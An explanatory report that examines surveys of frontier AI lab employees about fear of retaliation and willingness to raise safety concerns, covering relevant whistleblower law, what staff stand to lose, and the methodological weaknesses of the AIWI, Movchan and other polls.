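# Surveys of AI lab employees on fear of retaliation and willingness to raise safety concerns

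## What these surveys ask and what staff have to lose

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft AI. Since 2024, researchers and nonprofit groups have asked people who work at or close to these companies whether employees who think something is unsafe would speak up, to whom, and what they could lose by doing so. There are few such studies, and their samples are small.

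The surveys all bear on whether, if somebody inside a frontier lab saw a serious safety problem, anyone else would hear of it. Outsiders have few other ways of finding out. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (December 2025) points out that some dangers could arise long before a lab releases a model, while only its own staff are using it.

*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes disclosure to the employer, to a government body and to the public, usually through the press. Telling a manager, a hotline or the company's legal team is internal disclosure, while telling a regulator, a legislator, a journalist or the public is external. The legal risks also differ. American trade secret law exempts a whistleblower who passes a secret to a lawyer or a government official, but not one who passes it to a journalist. On its own, the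 survey question "would you report a problem?" therefore covers acts that carry quite different risks.

### Five quantities and their denominators

Five separate facts about a workforce are easy to confuse: how many people have seen a problem, how many stayed silent about one, how many fear retaliation, how many say they would report a problem, and how many have suffered retaliation for reporting one.

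Dana, a hypothetical engineer, runs safety tests at a frontier lab. She finds that the company has published her team's test result for an early version of a model as though it described the final version. She tells her manager, who promises to look into it. Nothing changes, she lets the matter drop, and six months later her promotion does not come through.

Dana then receives a questionnaire. She reports that she has seen a serious problem. Whether she stayed silent depends on how the question is worded, because she spoke to her manager but told no one outside her team. She expects little harm from talking to her manager again and a good deal from writing to a regulator, so her perceived reprisal risk (how likely and how severe she thinks retaliation would be) depends on whom she tells. She says she would go to a regulator if lives were at stake, and she may well mean it, but she has never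 done it. She does not know whether she has suffered retaliation, because promotions stall for ordinary reasons too. Depending on its questions, a survey could accurately count Dana as an employee who raised a concern and kept her job or as an employee afraid to go to the authorities.

Her uncertainty about the promotion is typical. Retaliation means any harm done to an employee for raising a concern, from dismissal to exclusion from projects. The two sides often dispute the employer's motive, as OpenAI and a safety executive it dismissed in January 2026 do. California's statute for frontier AI staff divides the burden of proof. Under Labor Code section 1107.1, which FindLaw reproduces, the employee has to show that retaliation for a protected report contributed to the harm. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way regardless. A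 questionnaire has no such procedure, so it measures how many people believe they suffered retaliation.

The choice of denominator can change a result as much as the wording of the question. Suppose a hypothetical lab has 1,000 staff, all of whom answer honestly.

| Quantity | People to whom the question applies | Number answering yes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw a serious problem | All 1,000 staff | 200 | 20% |
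| Told nobody about it | The 200 who saw one | 80 | 40% |
| Expects reprisal for reporting | All 1,000 staff | 450 | 45% |
| Says they would report | All 1,000 staff | 700 | 70% |
| Suffered retaliation | The 120 who reported | 18 | 15% |

The 80 witnesses who said nothing are 8% of the staff but 40% of those who had something to report. The 18 people who suffered retaliation are 1.8% of the staff, or about one in seven of those who reported. A company could quote the lower figures and a critic the higher ones, and both would be accurate.

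The all-staff figure can also change for reasons unrelated to candour. If only 50 people see a problem the following year and 20 of them keep quiet, the figure falls from 8% to 2%, although witnesses are as reluctant as before. Dismissals can lower the measured retaliation rate. If the company had dismissed six of the 18, a survey of current staff would find 12 cases among 114 remaining reporters, or 10.5%, because the people with the worst experience would no longer work there. The 15% is also a poor guide to what would have happened to the 80 who kept quiet, since they may have done so because they had more to fear.

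Willingness is the least reliable of the five. In the invented lab, 70% say they would report, while 60% of actual witnesses did. A gap in that direction would be unsurprising, since a hypothetical report carries no risk.

Whether a warning gets outside the lab depends on how many people know about the problem as well as how willing each of them is to report it, so even a perfect measure of individual willingness would not be enough to predict it. If each witness has a 5% chance of going to a regulator and ten people decide independently, the chance that at least one goes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. This is probably an overestimate, because colleagues share a manager and a contract, and each may assume that someone else has already spoken. Still, secrecy between teams reduces the number of witnesses, so it could suppress a warning about as effectively as fear does.

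### Fear and futility

An employee may keep quiet because she expects punishment or because she expects nothing to change. Counting the employees who stayed silent doesn't distinguish these reasons, which need different remedies. A ban on retaliation or an anonymous hotline helps with fear, but does little for someone who thinks her report will go unread. She would need some sign that it had reached a person with the power to act.

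California's frontier AI law, SB 53, forbids retaliation and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process for certain safety staff. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. It must also share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but these requirements do not oblige it to fix the problem.

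Employees have more reason to doubt that reporting outside the company will change anything. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that California's Attorney General, who receives these reports, has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports from the companies, lacks clear powers to make them change their conduct. An employee could fully trust the ban on retaliation and still think it pointless to go to the state. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, had recommended a dedicated government hotline or office for AI disclosures, partly to assure whistleblowers that officials would use the information.

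Lab staff have given several reasons for not raising concerns. Wilson and colleagues quote respondents to an anonymous survey of AI employees, one of whom expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another knew of no government channel and believed that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement. Not knowing of a channel is probably the easiest of these problems to fix. These few quotations show that some AI staff have these reasons, but not how common each reason is.

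Futility may matter more than fear in the cases that reach the press. The journalist who wrote Transformer's article has worked with many whistleblowers and says they usually raise a concern informally more than once. Almost all then try an official channel before approaching the press. This is one reporter's experience with people who eventually came forward, so it leaves out everyone who gave up after the first conversation.

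Researchers could ask employees who say they would not report a concern two follow-up questions: would you report if you were certain of no reprisal, and would you report if you were certain that somebody would act on it? Employees who change their answer only for the second question are held back by doubt that anyone would act, which a better anti-retaliation policy would not address.

### What staff stand to lose

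The largest stake is often equity. Labs pay much of their staff's compensation in shares or similar rights that vest, or are earned in instalments, over several years. Employees who lose their jobs normally lose the unvested part automatically. Vested shares are safer but can still be at risk. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company made his vested equity conditional on a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise it. Gantt, a law student writing for the OnLabor blog, puts the stake at about $1.7 million, while *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts it at nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo refused to sign, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

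Staff at a lab whose shares do not trade publicly have a further worry because they often depend on tender offers, occasions when the company lets them sell their shares. Sayidali and colleagues argue that control over these offers gives the employer unusual leverage. Equity can also discourage disclosure without any threat. An employee whose warning delays a product may lower the value of her own shares and those of her colleagues, and a survey question about "retaliation" would not measure that loss.

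Most OpenAI staff are at-will employees, according to Transformer, which in American law means the company can dismiss them at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. Confidentiality agreements add a threat of legal action. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits and investigates for Congress, that found sweeping agreements deter reporting even when no court would enforce them, because employees do not know they are unenforceable. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 21F-17 forbids companies to impede reports of securities violations to the agency, including through such agreements. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal year 2024, but Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes weaker enforcement since.

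Arbitration clauses move disputes from open court to private hearings. Meta enforced one against Sarah Wynn-Williams, Facebook's former director of public policy, to stop her promoting her book about the company.

Only a few companies do this work, so an employee who falls out with one of them has few other places to find a job. The Institute for Law & AI adds that spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI, and that SB 53, unlike the EU's whistleblower directive, does not protect family members. Staff on work visas may also risk their right to stay in the country. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the federal bill of that name should cover retaliation through immigration status, which its current text does not mention.

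### The law in late 2026

No US federal statute in force is written for AI staff. The Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank Acts protect reports of securities fraud and related financial offences, and the Whistleblower Protection Act, which extends to "substantial and specific" dangers, covers only government employees. In California, Labor Code section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a breach of the law to a public agency or a superior. SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, also protects reports of catastrophic risk where nobody has broken a law, but only if they come from "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed that group. Contractors fall outside it. The definition of catastrophic risk, in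 section 1107 as FindLaw gives it, requires a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, certain autonomous crimes or loss of control. Gantt's example of an employee who had warned early that chatbots could foster emotional attachment and contribute to psychotic episodes would probably fail this test. According to a guide for lab staff by the evaluation nonprofit METR (2026), the Whistleblowing Directive gives enforceable protection to people whose contracts fall under EU law. The directive covers breaches of EU law, and the AI Act obliges developers of the largest models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so a company that ignores a danger may be in breach, but one that has assessed and accepted it may not be.

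This gap in protection for reporting lawful but dangerous conduct was a main complaint of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter by current and former lab staff. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would narrow it by protecting employees and contractors who disclose a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Gitau and colleagues object to the word "appropriately", since an employer could cite almost any response as a defence. They also want the bill to list equity among its remedies, because the case law on unvested shares is unsettled.

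The bill was referred to a Senate committee in May 2025, and LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, still listed that referral as the latest action in June 2026. That month the bill's sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, and Senator Chris Coons introduced nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorization bill. Sayidali and colleagues still described the amendment as a proposal in August. A House discussion draft from June, Representative Obernolte's office's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also has an anti-retaliation section.

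An Illinois statute with whistleblower provisions similar to those in California's SB 53 takes effect on 1 January 2027. METR thinks one of its clauses may protect disclosure to the press, which SB 53 does not protect. But U.S. Senate negotiators have been working on a draft that would override state AI laws, according to a September report, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). SB 53 was still California's main frontier AI law in mid-November, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026).

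## Anonymous surveys of people who work on AI

Three surveys since 2025 bear on whether people who work on AI withhold their concerns. A Berlin non-profit that supports whistleblowers ran one in 2025 and had opened another, with Coventry University, by June 2026. Both approached staff at frontier labs, but the non-profit has released only fragments of the first survey and apparently nothing yet from the second. Movchan Agency, a British public relations firm, published a poll with percentages in October 2026, but it covers "AI workers" in general. So nobody outside the labs can yet say what share of frontier lab staff fear retaliation.

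### The OAISIS/Third Opinion survey

The non-profit ran its first survey under the name OAISIS/Third Opinion and is now called the AI Whistleblower Initiative, or AIWI. Its social media profile lists the old name and its host, the association Whistleblower Netzwerk (AIWI, 2025). According to The Information, AIWI advocates legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. It also supports individual insiders. Evidence that lab staff are frightened or badly informed helps with both, so AIWI has an interest in finding it. The labs have an interest in the opposite result. They also have much better access to staff, since a lab could invite all its employees at once, while an outside group has to find them one at a time.

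Wilson and colleagues gave the first account of the results in June 2025, writing to persuade Congress to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, was one of the five authors. Their account consists of two sentences and three quotations. It describes the respondents only as AI employees and gives no percentages, question wording, dates or number of respondents. It also doesn't explain how OAISIS found them or checked that they worked where they said they did.

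The claim also changes between the body of the paper and its executive summary. In the body, the survey indicates that employees either do not know of channels for reporting concerns or fear retaliation if they use them. According to the executive summary, "anonymous surveys", in the plural, indicate that employees are afraid of retaliation. If 60 of 100 respondents had never heard of a channel and ten were afraid to use one, only the sentence in the body would be a fair description.

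Two of the three quotations are about subtle reprisals and confidentiality agreements. In the third, an employee suspects that an anonymous tip to the press may work best when a problem is serious and urgent, but would prefer a more direct and structured channel if one existed. If that view is common, it is awkward for both labs and employees, because telling a journalist carries more legal risk than telling an official.

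All three quotations are labelled "AI employee", so they could come from three people or from one. The respondent who knew of no government channel writes in the past tense about agreements signed with "the company", which suggests they had already left. The method is also uncertain, because AIWI's *Call on AI Companies*, a campaign post from the summer of 2025, reuses one of the quotations and credits it to interviews with insiders.

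*The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an interview with Koch on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, gives a few rough proportions. Its introduction refers to a survey of employees at frontier AI developers, presumably the same one. Most respondents did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy. About half were not confident that they could tell whether something they had observed was a serious cause for concern. On a further question about confidence, the share lacking it was "literally 100%". The sample may have been small, since a unanimous answer is less likely in a large one. The introduction also mentions talks with more than 100 governance researchers, but that number is not the survey's sample size.

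The finding that half of respondents doubted their own judgement is the most interesting of these, because neither fear nor futility explains it. Both assume an employee who is sure she has something to report. Dana, the hypothetical engineer whose lab published her test result under the wrong model version, might be unsure whether this was a clerical error or deliberate deception, and wait until she knew. A ban on retaliation would not help her decide. Confidential advice from someone technically competent might, and she would need it before making any report. This result also suits its sponsor, since AIWI supports insiders, but it is plausible on its face.

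The low awareness of company policies is less surprising, since five of six companies did not publish theirs, according to AIWI's campaign post. But employees may be able to read policies on the company intranet that outsiders cannot see, so the lack of publication does not necessarily explain the low awareness. The survey also predates two changes that may have raised awareness. Some labs had published their policies by December 2025, according to Transformer, and California's requirement for an anonymous internal reporting process came into force a month later.

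Wilson and colleagues promised further quantitative and qualitative analysis "in the coming months", but eighteen months later none appears to have come out. In 2026 AIWI did publish a collection of 6 named whistleblowers' cases and 16 anonymous reports from frontier AI and big tech companies. The collection covers only people who spoke up, so it cannot show how many of their colleagues kept quiet.

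AIWI may have had a decent reason to withhold the analysis. With few respondents, a breakdown by company and job could identify someone, and the group may also have thought the sample too small for percentages. But publishing the total number of respondents and the list of questions would not have identified anyone, and it would have made the fragments much more useful.

### AIWI and Coventry University's survey of six labs

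The second survey's design is much better documented. AIWI developed it with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved its structure and questions. Ethics boards mainly consider whether a study treats its participants properly, so the approval is a good sign about consent and data handling but little evidence about whether the people who answer resemble those who don't. The university also hosts doctoral research comparing AI whistleblowing in the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, and the researcher writes approvingly of financial rewards for reporting.

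AIWI tells prospective respondents that it will use the results for its own strategy and for research on the "ecosystem", and that it does not compare or rank companies. That promise is meant to remove a motive for dishonest answers, since employees cannot improve or worsen their lab's ranking if there isn't one. On the same page, AIWI says it works with regulators and is building a coalition against preemption, meaning a federal law that would override state AI laws. Readers therefore know AIWI's politics before they begin the survey, and employees who share those politics are probably more likely to continue.

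Not ranking companies also has a drawback, because a pooled result depends on how many people answer from each one. Suppose that 10% of staff at one lab fear retaliation and 90% at another. If 30 people answer from the first lab and ten from the second, the pooled figure is 30%. If ten answer from the first and 30 from the second, it is 70%, although nothing has changed at either lab. To interpret a pooled result, an outsider would need at least the number of respondents from each company, which AIWI could publish without ranking the companies.

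#### Who can answer, and how they hear of it

Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta is eligible. That includes recruiters and salespeople, who may never be involved in safety testing. The list specifies an AI division for Google and Microsoft but not for Meta, so it could also include Meta employees who work on advertising. A result for all staff would mean something different from a result for people who evaluate models. The wording does not mention former employees or contractors, so any figure for retaliation may leave out people a lab dismissed.

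AIWI refers to "specific recruitment strategies" without describing them. A public page also has a button that opens the survey, so some respondents could take it without an invitation. Neither route uses a list of all eligible staff, so AIWI cannot calculate a response rate (the share of those invited who answered), except perhaps for people it contacted individually.

Companies may have resisted AIWI's efforts to recruit respondents. Transformer reported in December 2025 that an AI company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a separate campaign, which asked the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblower channels. An employee who had heard about the letter could reasonably conclude that her employer would dislike her filling in AIWI's next questionnaire. The survey would then lose respondents at the lab where fear is highest, and the results would understate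 how afraid the staff are.

#### From the first click to the last question

If Dana decides to take part, AIWI first asks her what device and network she is using. She can begin if she is on a personal device and a private network. If she is on a work device or an insecure network, she should scan a QR code and continue on her own phone. This is sensible because an employer can often see which websites people visit on its computers, whatever the survey's host promises.

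Dana then reaches a core survey that takes about five minutes, followed by an optional extended one that takes about ten. All questions are optional, including the one about her employer. They cover concerns that staff could raise, barriers to speaking up, how people evaluate concerns, and channels for disclosure. AIWI does not print the questions on its public page. The phrase "barriers to speaking up" presupposes that there are some. A neutral questionnaire would also let Dana answer that nothing stopped her.

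The short core probably brings in people who would have abandoned a fifteen-minute form. Those who continue to the extended part likely have more to say, so AIWI should not present percentages from the two parts as though they described the same group.

Optional questions cause a similar difficulty. If 80 people start the survey, 60 answer a question on retaliation and 30 say they fear it, the figure is 50% of those who answered and 37.5% of those who started. Had everybody answered, it would have been between 37.5% and 62.5%, depending on the answers of the other 20. People might skip a question out of boredom or fear. Fear is especially likely to affect the question about employers, because the most nervous respondents have the most reason to leave it blank, and AIWI could not then assign them to a lab.

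Finally, Dana can leave contact details, which AIWI says it keeps apart from her answers, or book an interview through the encrypted services of the Swiss company Proton. AIWI suggests using an email alias for the booking. Apple's Hide My Email, one of its suggestions, would work because it generates a random forwarding address. AIWI also recommends adding "+survey" to the username of a Google account, but this would do little to hide Dana's identity because the address still displays her username.

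#### Checking strangers without identifying them

AIWI has to confirm that a respondent works at a frontier lab without learning who they are. Asking for a company email address would confirm their employment but also reveal their identity, so AIWI relies on a combination of weaker checks, each with its own problems.

AIWI begins with what it calls verified entry points. The idea seems to be that AIWI can infer something about respondents from the trusted route through which they received the link. A narrower route makes this inference more reliable, but it also makes respondents easier to identify. If AIWI passes a link to 20 members of a safety team, any answer through that link comes from one of those 20 people or someone they forwarded it to. If five of them are managers and only one of the five joined this year, two ordinary questions about role and length of service would be enough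 to identify that person.

The survey also contains "trivial" questions on industry details that only an insider should know. It is hard to set the right difficulty for these questions. A chatbot can answer anything public, and former staff, contractors and well-connected journalists can answer a good deal that isn't. If AIWI makes the questions harder, it will start to reject genuine employees who joined last month or work in another building. A question about a particular lab would also reveal the respondent's employer, which she may keep private. Every question is optional, so a real employee can skip all of these, and AIWI must then decide whether to believe her.

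After collecting the answers, AIWI scans them for contradictions that suggest bad faith and removes those responses. The scan could catch careless impostors, but also honest people with complicated histories. A respondent might truthfully say that she reported a problem, that she told nobody outside her team, and that she doesn't know whether she suffered retaliation, and the software could flag those answers as random clicking. A few such decisions matter in a small survey. If 20 of 40 genuine respondents fear retaliation and five undetected impostors all claim to, the result rises from 50% to 56%. If AIWI instead wrongly deletes five of the 20 who fear retaliation, it falls to 43%. The eventual report should give the number of deleted responses and the rule for deleting them, preferably one that AIWI set before looking at the answers.

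AIWI's privacy promises do not quite fit with these checks. It advertises "no metadata collection", but it also says it monitors metadata on survey completion and inconsistent navigation patterns. (Metadata here means information about how someone filled in the form, such as how long it took, rather than their answers.) The practice may well be harmless, since a survey can record timings without recording who someone is, and AIWI says it does not track IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. But the two statements cannot both be literally true, and neither can the claim elsewhere on the page that "no data is being recorded". The page's readers build software, so they are the people most likely to notice, and those worried about their jobs might leave without taking the survey.

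#### What has come out of it

AIWI's page gives no opening date, closing date or target number of respondents. The survey was open by June 2026, and AIWI says it will publish a report. As of early December, neither the report nor any partial results appear to have come out.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, who dispute its account of the reasons. Staff who answered the survey after that may have been more fearful than those who answered before. When AIWI publishes its results, it could report the two groups separately, provided that it kept the date of each response, which is a piece of metadata.

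### The Movchan Agency poll

Movchan Agency does public relations for technology startups, which mostly means persuading journalists to write about them. Such firms often get their own names into the news by publishing a surprising percentage about a topical subject. This poll got the agency coverage on the technology site Tech.co, where *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported it on 26 October and linked to the agency's blog.

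Some of the results could also help the agency's business, because an executive who read them might decide to spend more on communications. Many respondents said they would leave their employer for one with a more honest public position, and nearly one in four thought their company overstated what its AI could do.

The agency has a recent history of deceiving journalists. Harrison Dupré's *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots* (2026) described an email from a publicist called June Barton, whose portrait still had the watermark of a website that generates artificial faces. The domain in her email address redirected to Movchan's site. According to *PR Firm Used AI-Generated Publicists to Pitch Journalists* (2026), a summary by the Public Relations Society of America, the agency's founder, Nadya Movchan, confirmed that 15 of the names it had used were fabricated. Clients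 said they had not known.

Tech.eu's *When AI starts pretending to be your PR team, it's a problem* (2026) reports her explanation that the agency's email domain had developed a poor reputation some months earlier, so she bought ready-made mailboxes as a stopgap, with names and pictures already added by the vendor. Journalists found pitches from the invented publicists dating back to 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a stopgap of a few months. She conceded that the work fell below her standards and promised that it would not happen again.

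None of this shows that Movchan made up its respondents, but the investigation concerned invented people and came out less than three months before the poll. Readers normally trust that a sponsor's respondents exist and do the jobs they claim to do, but it is reasonable to ask this sponsor for evidence.

#### Who the "AI workers" were

Mousicos gives the percentages but does not say how many people responded, or when or how the agency found them. Her article calls them AI workers and "those working directly on the technology". The web address of the agency's blog post contains the phrase "the people building AI".

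These labels could cover very different groups. If the agency bought a sample from a commercial survey panel, "AI worker" might mean anyone who ticked a box saying their job involved AI. If it asked its own contacts, the respondents might be founders and early employees of startups. If it posted an open link on social media, people with a grievance would have had the most reason to respond. An engineer who adds a chatbot to a bank's website works on AI by some definitions, but her silence in a meeting has little effect on whether anyone learns about a dangerous model.

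The headline figures combine all these people into one group, so readers can't extract a result for frontier labs from them. Frontier labs employ only a small fraction of the people who work on AI, and a general sample could easily include none of their staff. The answers about equity suggest that many respondents held shares or options, but employees at thousands of startups hold them too.

#### One question, several answers

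According to Mousicos, 82% of respondents said they had stayed quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. A single survey item combined the three types of concern, the silence and the reason for it.

An employee might have a safety concern that a model helps people to make weapons, a capability concern that it can't do what the sales team has promised, or an accuracy concern that a chart in the quarterly presentation is wrong. Holding back any of these counts as the same "yes", so the 82% figure doesn't show how many respondents held back about safety. Among 100 respondents, it could be 70 of the 82 or only five. Yet the headline on Mousicos's article is that 82% of AI workers "stay quiet on safety", and the agency's blog address also mentions only safety.

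Another of the poll's results roughly narrows down what the concerns were. If fewer than 25% of all respondents think their company overstates its AI, then at least 57% (82 minus 25) stayed quiet about something at some point but do not now hold that view. The concerns may have been safety worries or many small doubts about accuracy, but for most respondents they probably did not include a standing belief that the company misleads the public.

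The question is also easy to answer "yes" to, because the wording Mousicos gives sets no time limit and one meeting is enough. Someone who has raised nine concerns in her career and withheld a tenth counts as having stayed silent. So does someone who kept quiet in the meeting but went to her manager straight afterwards, which is why Dana might answer "yes" even though she reported her problem. Most people who have worked in an office for a few years could probably remember such an occasion, which makes 82% less startling than it looks.

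The question also assumes a motive. Because it includes the words "professionally risky", a respondent who kept quiet because she thought nobody would act, or because a colleague had already made the point, has no accurate answer. She can say "yes" and accept a motive that wasn't hers, or say "no" and be counted with the people who spoke up and those who never had a concern. The question therefore can't distinguish people who were afraid to speak from people who thought it would be futile, and its wording steers respondents towards fear.

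Among respondents who had stayed silent, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist as a reason, and 40% cited fear of losing equity or vesting. Both fears are realistic at a frontier lab. But these respondents had agreed just before this question that speaking felt risky, so answers that named risks were to be expected.

It is also unclear whether these percentages are shares of all respondents or only of those who had stayed silent. If 54% of all respondents had stayed silent more than once, then two thirds of the silent group (54 out of 82) had done so. If the 54% refers only to the silent group, then 44% of all respondents had done so. The 42% and 40% probably refer to the silent group, which would mean that about 34% of all respondents feared a blacklist and 33% feared for their equity. These two figures can't be added without knowing whether people could choose more than one reason. If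 they could, between 42% and 82% of the silent group gave at least one of the two.

Mousicos reports that 72% of the poll's respondents would personally support a "memorandum", presumably meaning a moratorium, to pause AI capability. Either most people who build AI would like to pause it, or people who would like to pause it were more willing to answer. If the second explanation is right, it would also raise the figure for silence over safety, since people with more worries have more to keep quiet about.

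The agency would have done better to split the item into three questions. The first could have asked whether, in the past twelve months, the respondent had been concerned that her company's AI might seriously harm someone. The second could have asked those who said yes whether they told anybody, and whom. The third could have asked those who told nobody to choose their reasons from a list that included "I didn't think it would change anything" and "I wasn't sure I was right". The headline figure would almost certainly have been smaller.

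### Other polls of AI staff

The workplace app Blind does not appear to have published a poll on safety concerns at frontier labs. It seems well suited to one, since its users discuss their employers anonymously but sign up with a work email address, an identity check that AIWI does not have. A Blind poll from July 2026 does separate out AI staff, but it concerns layoffs. ThePrint's *66% of AI workers in India expect job cuts* (2026) reports that Blind questioned 1,552 professionals based in India, and that 66% of those working in AI and machine learning expected layoffs or significant cuts within three to six months. People who expect job cuts may be more careful about annoying a manager, but the poll offers no evidence on that.

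One survey does concern speaking up, but at AI safety and evaluation organisations rather than at the labs. The Institute for Classical Dialogue, an independent organisation that studies how research teams reason together, used the Effective Altruism Forum to invite junior and mid-level staff at organisations such as METR, Apollo and Redwood to take a four-minute questionnaire. The survey focuses on how prestige can discourage criticism. For example, a junior researcher may keep a criticism to herself for fear of looking naive in front of someone whose papers she studied at university.

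Employees may stay silent even when their employer isn't vindictive. An embarrassed junior employee would have good reason to answer "yes" to Movchan's question about professional risk, and a law against retaliation would not make her more willing to speak up. As a measurement, though, the survey has a serious weakness in its invitation. There the institute reported no results, but told people before they answered that rank is the strongest predictor of self-censorship, that silence is probably a significant bottleneck in AI safety, and that telling staff "our doors are always open" is largely ineffective. People who disagreed had little incentive to fill in the form.

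Unions have also gathered evidence from other parts of the AI workforce. AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and TechEquity, which campaigns for fairness in the tech economy, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. Data workers prepare and check the material that companies use to train models, usually as employees of contractors. The survey dealt mainly with working conditions and found that 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities and a quarter relied on public assistance. These workers see much of what models produce and have much less money to fall back on than an engineer with vested shares, so their willingness to raise concerns should be surveyed separately. In September 2026, the British union United Tech & Allied Workers published testimony from people across the technology supply chain, including researchers at frontier labs. PyTorchKR's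 *AI Workers' Inquiry 2026* (2026) summarises its main conclusion as AI redistributing and intensifying work more often than removing it.

The table compares these surveys but omits the British testimony, which came from interviews. "Not given" means that the sponsor's public description or the published account of the results does not include the figure.

| Survey | Who could answer | Identity checks | Fieldwork | Respondents | Published results on speaking up |
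|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAISIS/Third Opinion | "AI employees", apparently at frontier labs | Not given | By June 2025 | Not given | Three quotations; most unaware whether a policy exists; about half unsure of their own judgement |
| AIWI and Coventry University | Any employee of six named labs | Entry links, insider questions, scan for contradictions | Open by June 2026; closing date not given | Not given | Apparently none so far |
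| Movchan Agency | "AI workers" | Not given | Not given; published October 2026 | Not given | 82% had stayed quiet in a meeting; 54% more than once |
| Institute for Classical Dialogue | Junior and mid-level staff at AI safety organisations | Not given | Not given | Not given | None with the invitation |
| Blind, India | Professionals based in India | Work email at sign-up | July 2026 | 1,552, of whom AI staff are a part | None; the reported result concerns layoffs |
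| AWU-CWA and TechEquity | Data workers in the US | Not given | Not given | 160, plus 15 interviews | None; the reported results concern working conditions |

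## How far a small, self-selected sample can be trusted

AIWI's respondents are self-selected because they choose to answer an open invitation, and they may differ from their colleagues in what the survey measures. When few people answer, the resulting error, called nonresponse bias, can be much larger than the margin of error reported with a poll.

Suppose a frontier lab employs 5,000 people and 1,500 of them, or 30%, fear retaliation. An outside group invites everyone to fill in a questionnaire, and 100 people respond, all honestly, for a response rate of 2%. The table shows two ways those 100 replies could come about.

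| | Frightened staff keener to answer | Frightened staff warier of answering |
|---|---|---|
| Replies from the 1,500 who are afraid | 60 (4%) | 15 (1%) |
| Replies from the 3,500 who are not | 40 (1.14%) | 85 (2.43%) |
| Survey result | 60% afraid | 15% afraid |
| Usual margin of error | ±10 points | ±7 points |
| True share | 30% | 30% |

A modest difference in response rates is enough to produce either result. In the survey with the 60% result, 4% of frightened staff responded, compared with just over 1% of everyone else.

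The bias depends on the ratio between the two response rates. The lab has three frightened employees for every seven others. If the frightened ones are 3.5 times as likely to answer, the respondents split 10.5 to 7, so 60% of them are frightened. A reader can also assume a ratio and work back from the result to the true share. With a result of 60%, the true share is 43% if frightened staff were twice as likely to answer as their colleagues, and 75% if they were half as likely.

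The usual margin of error is too small to cover either gap. For 100 replies it is at most 1.96 × √(0.25/100), or 9.8 points, so the two surveys would report ranges of about 50% to 70% and 8% to 22%, neither of which includes 30%. The formula accounts only for chance variation in a random sample, and these respondents selected themselves. Collecting more replies in the same way would narrow the margin without correcting the error. If 40% of frightened staff and 11.4% of the rest answered, the survey would have 1,000 replies, a result of 60% and a margin of 3 points. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) documents a real case in which large samples gave inaccurate results.

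Self-selection could plausibly make fear of retaliation at a frontier lab look either more or less common than it is. An employee who lost a promotion after raising a concern has a grievance to report, but also has the most to lose if the employer finds out. Colleagues who have never worried about retaliation risk nothing by answering, though they may not see why they should bother. The balance probably depends on who sponsors the survey, whether employees believe the promise of anonymity, and what has happened at the company lately. Since that balance could differ from lab to lab, it is unsafe to compare two labs even when they use identical questionnaires.

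### Bounds that need no assumptions

If 100 of 5,000 employees answer a survey and 60 of them are afraid of retaliation, the survey's figure is 60%. The true share is 1.2% (60 of 5,000) if none of the 4,900 employees who did not answer are afraid, and 99.2% (4,960 of 5,000) if all of them are. The survey cannot narrow that range without some assumption about the people who did not answer.

*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) applies this reasoning to election polls. Its example is a *New York Times* and Siena College poll from the summer of 2024, which reached 1,532 voters after calls to more than 113,000. The pollsters reported a margin of error of 2.8 points. Dominitz and Manski add the largest possible nonresponse bias to the sampling error and get a total margin of error of 49.3 points. When nothing is known about the people who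 didn't respond, they take the midpoint of the possible range as the best estimate. For the invented lab, this gives about 50%, plus or minus 49 points, and a survey result of 15% would have given almost the same answer.

The bounds are wider than any plausible range because they allow for all 4,900 silent employees feeling the same way. They are still useful because anyone who wants a narrower range has to state their assumptions. Someone who knows the lab might be confident that between 10% and 50% of the silent staff are afraid, which would put the true share across all staff between 11% and 50%. That range is usefully narrower, but nearly all of the narrowing comes from the guess, since the 100 replies make up only 2% of the staff.

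In the example, 60% of respondents are afraid, compared with 29% of the staff who did not answer. A sponsor who assumed that the two groups differed by no more than 10 points would wrongly put the true share of staff who are afraid between 50% and 70%.

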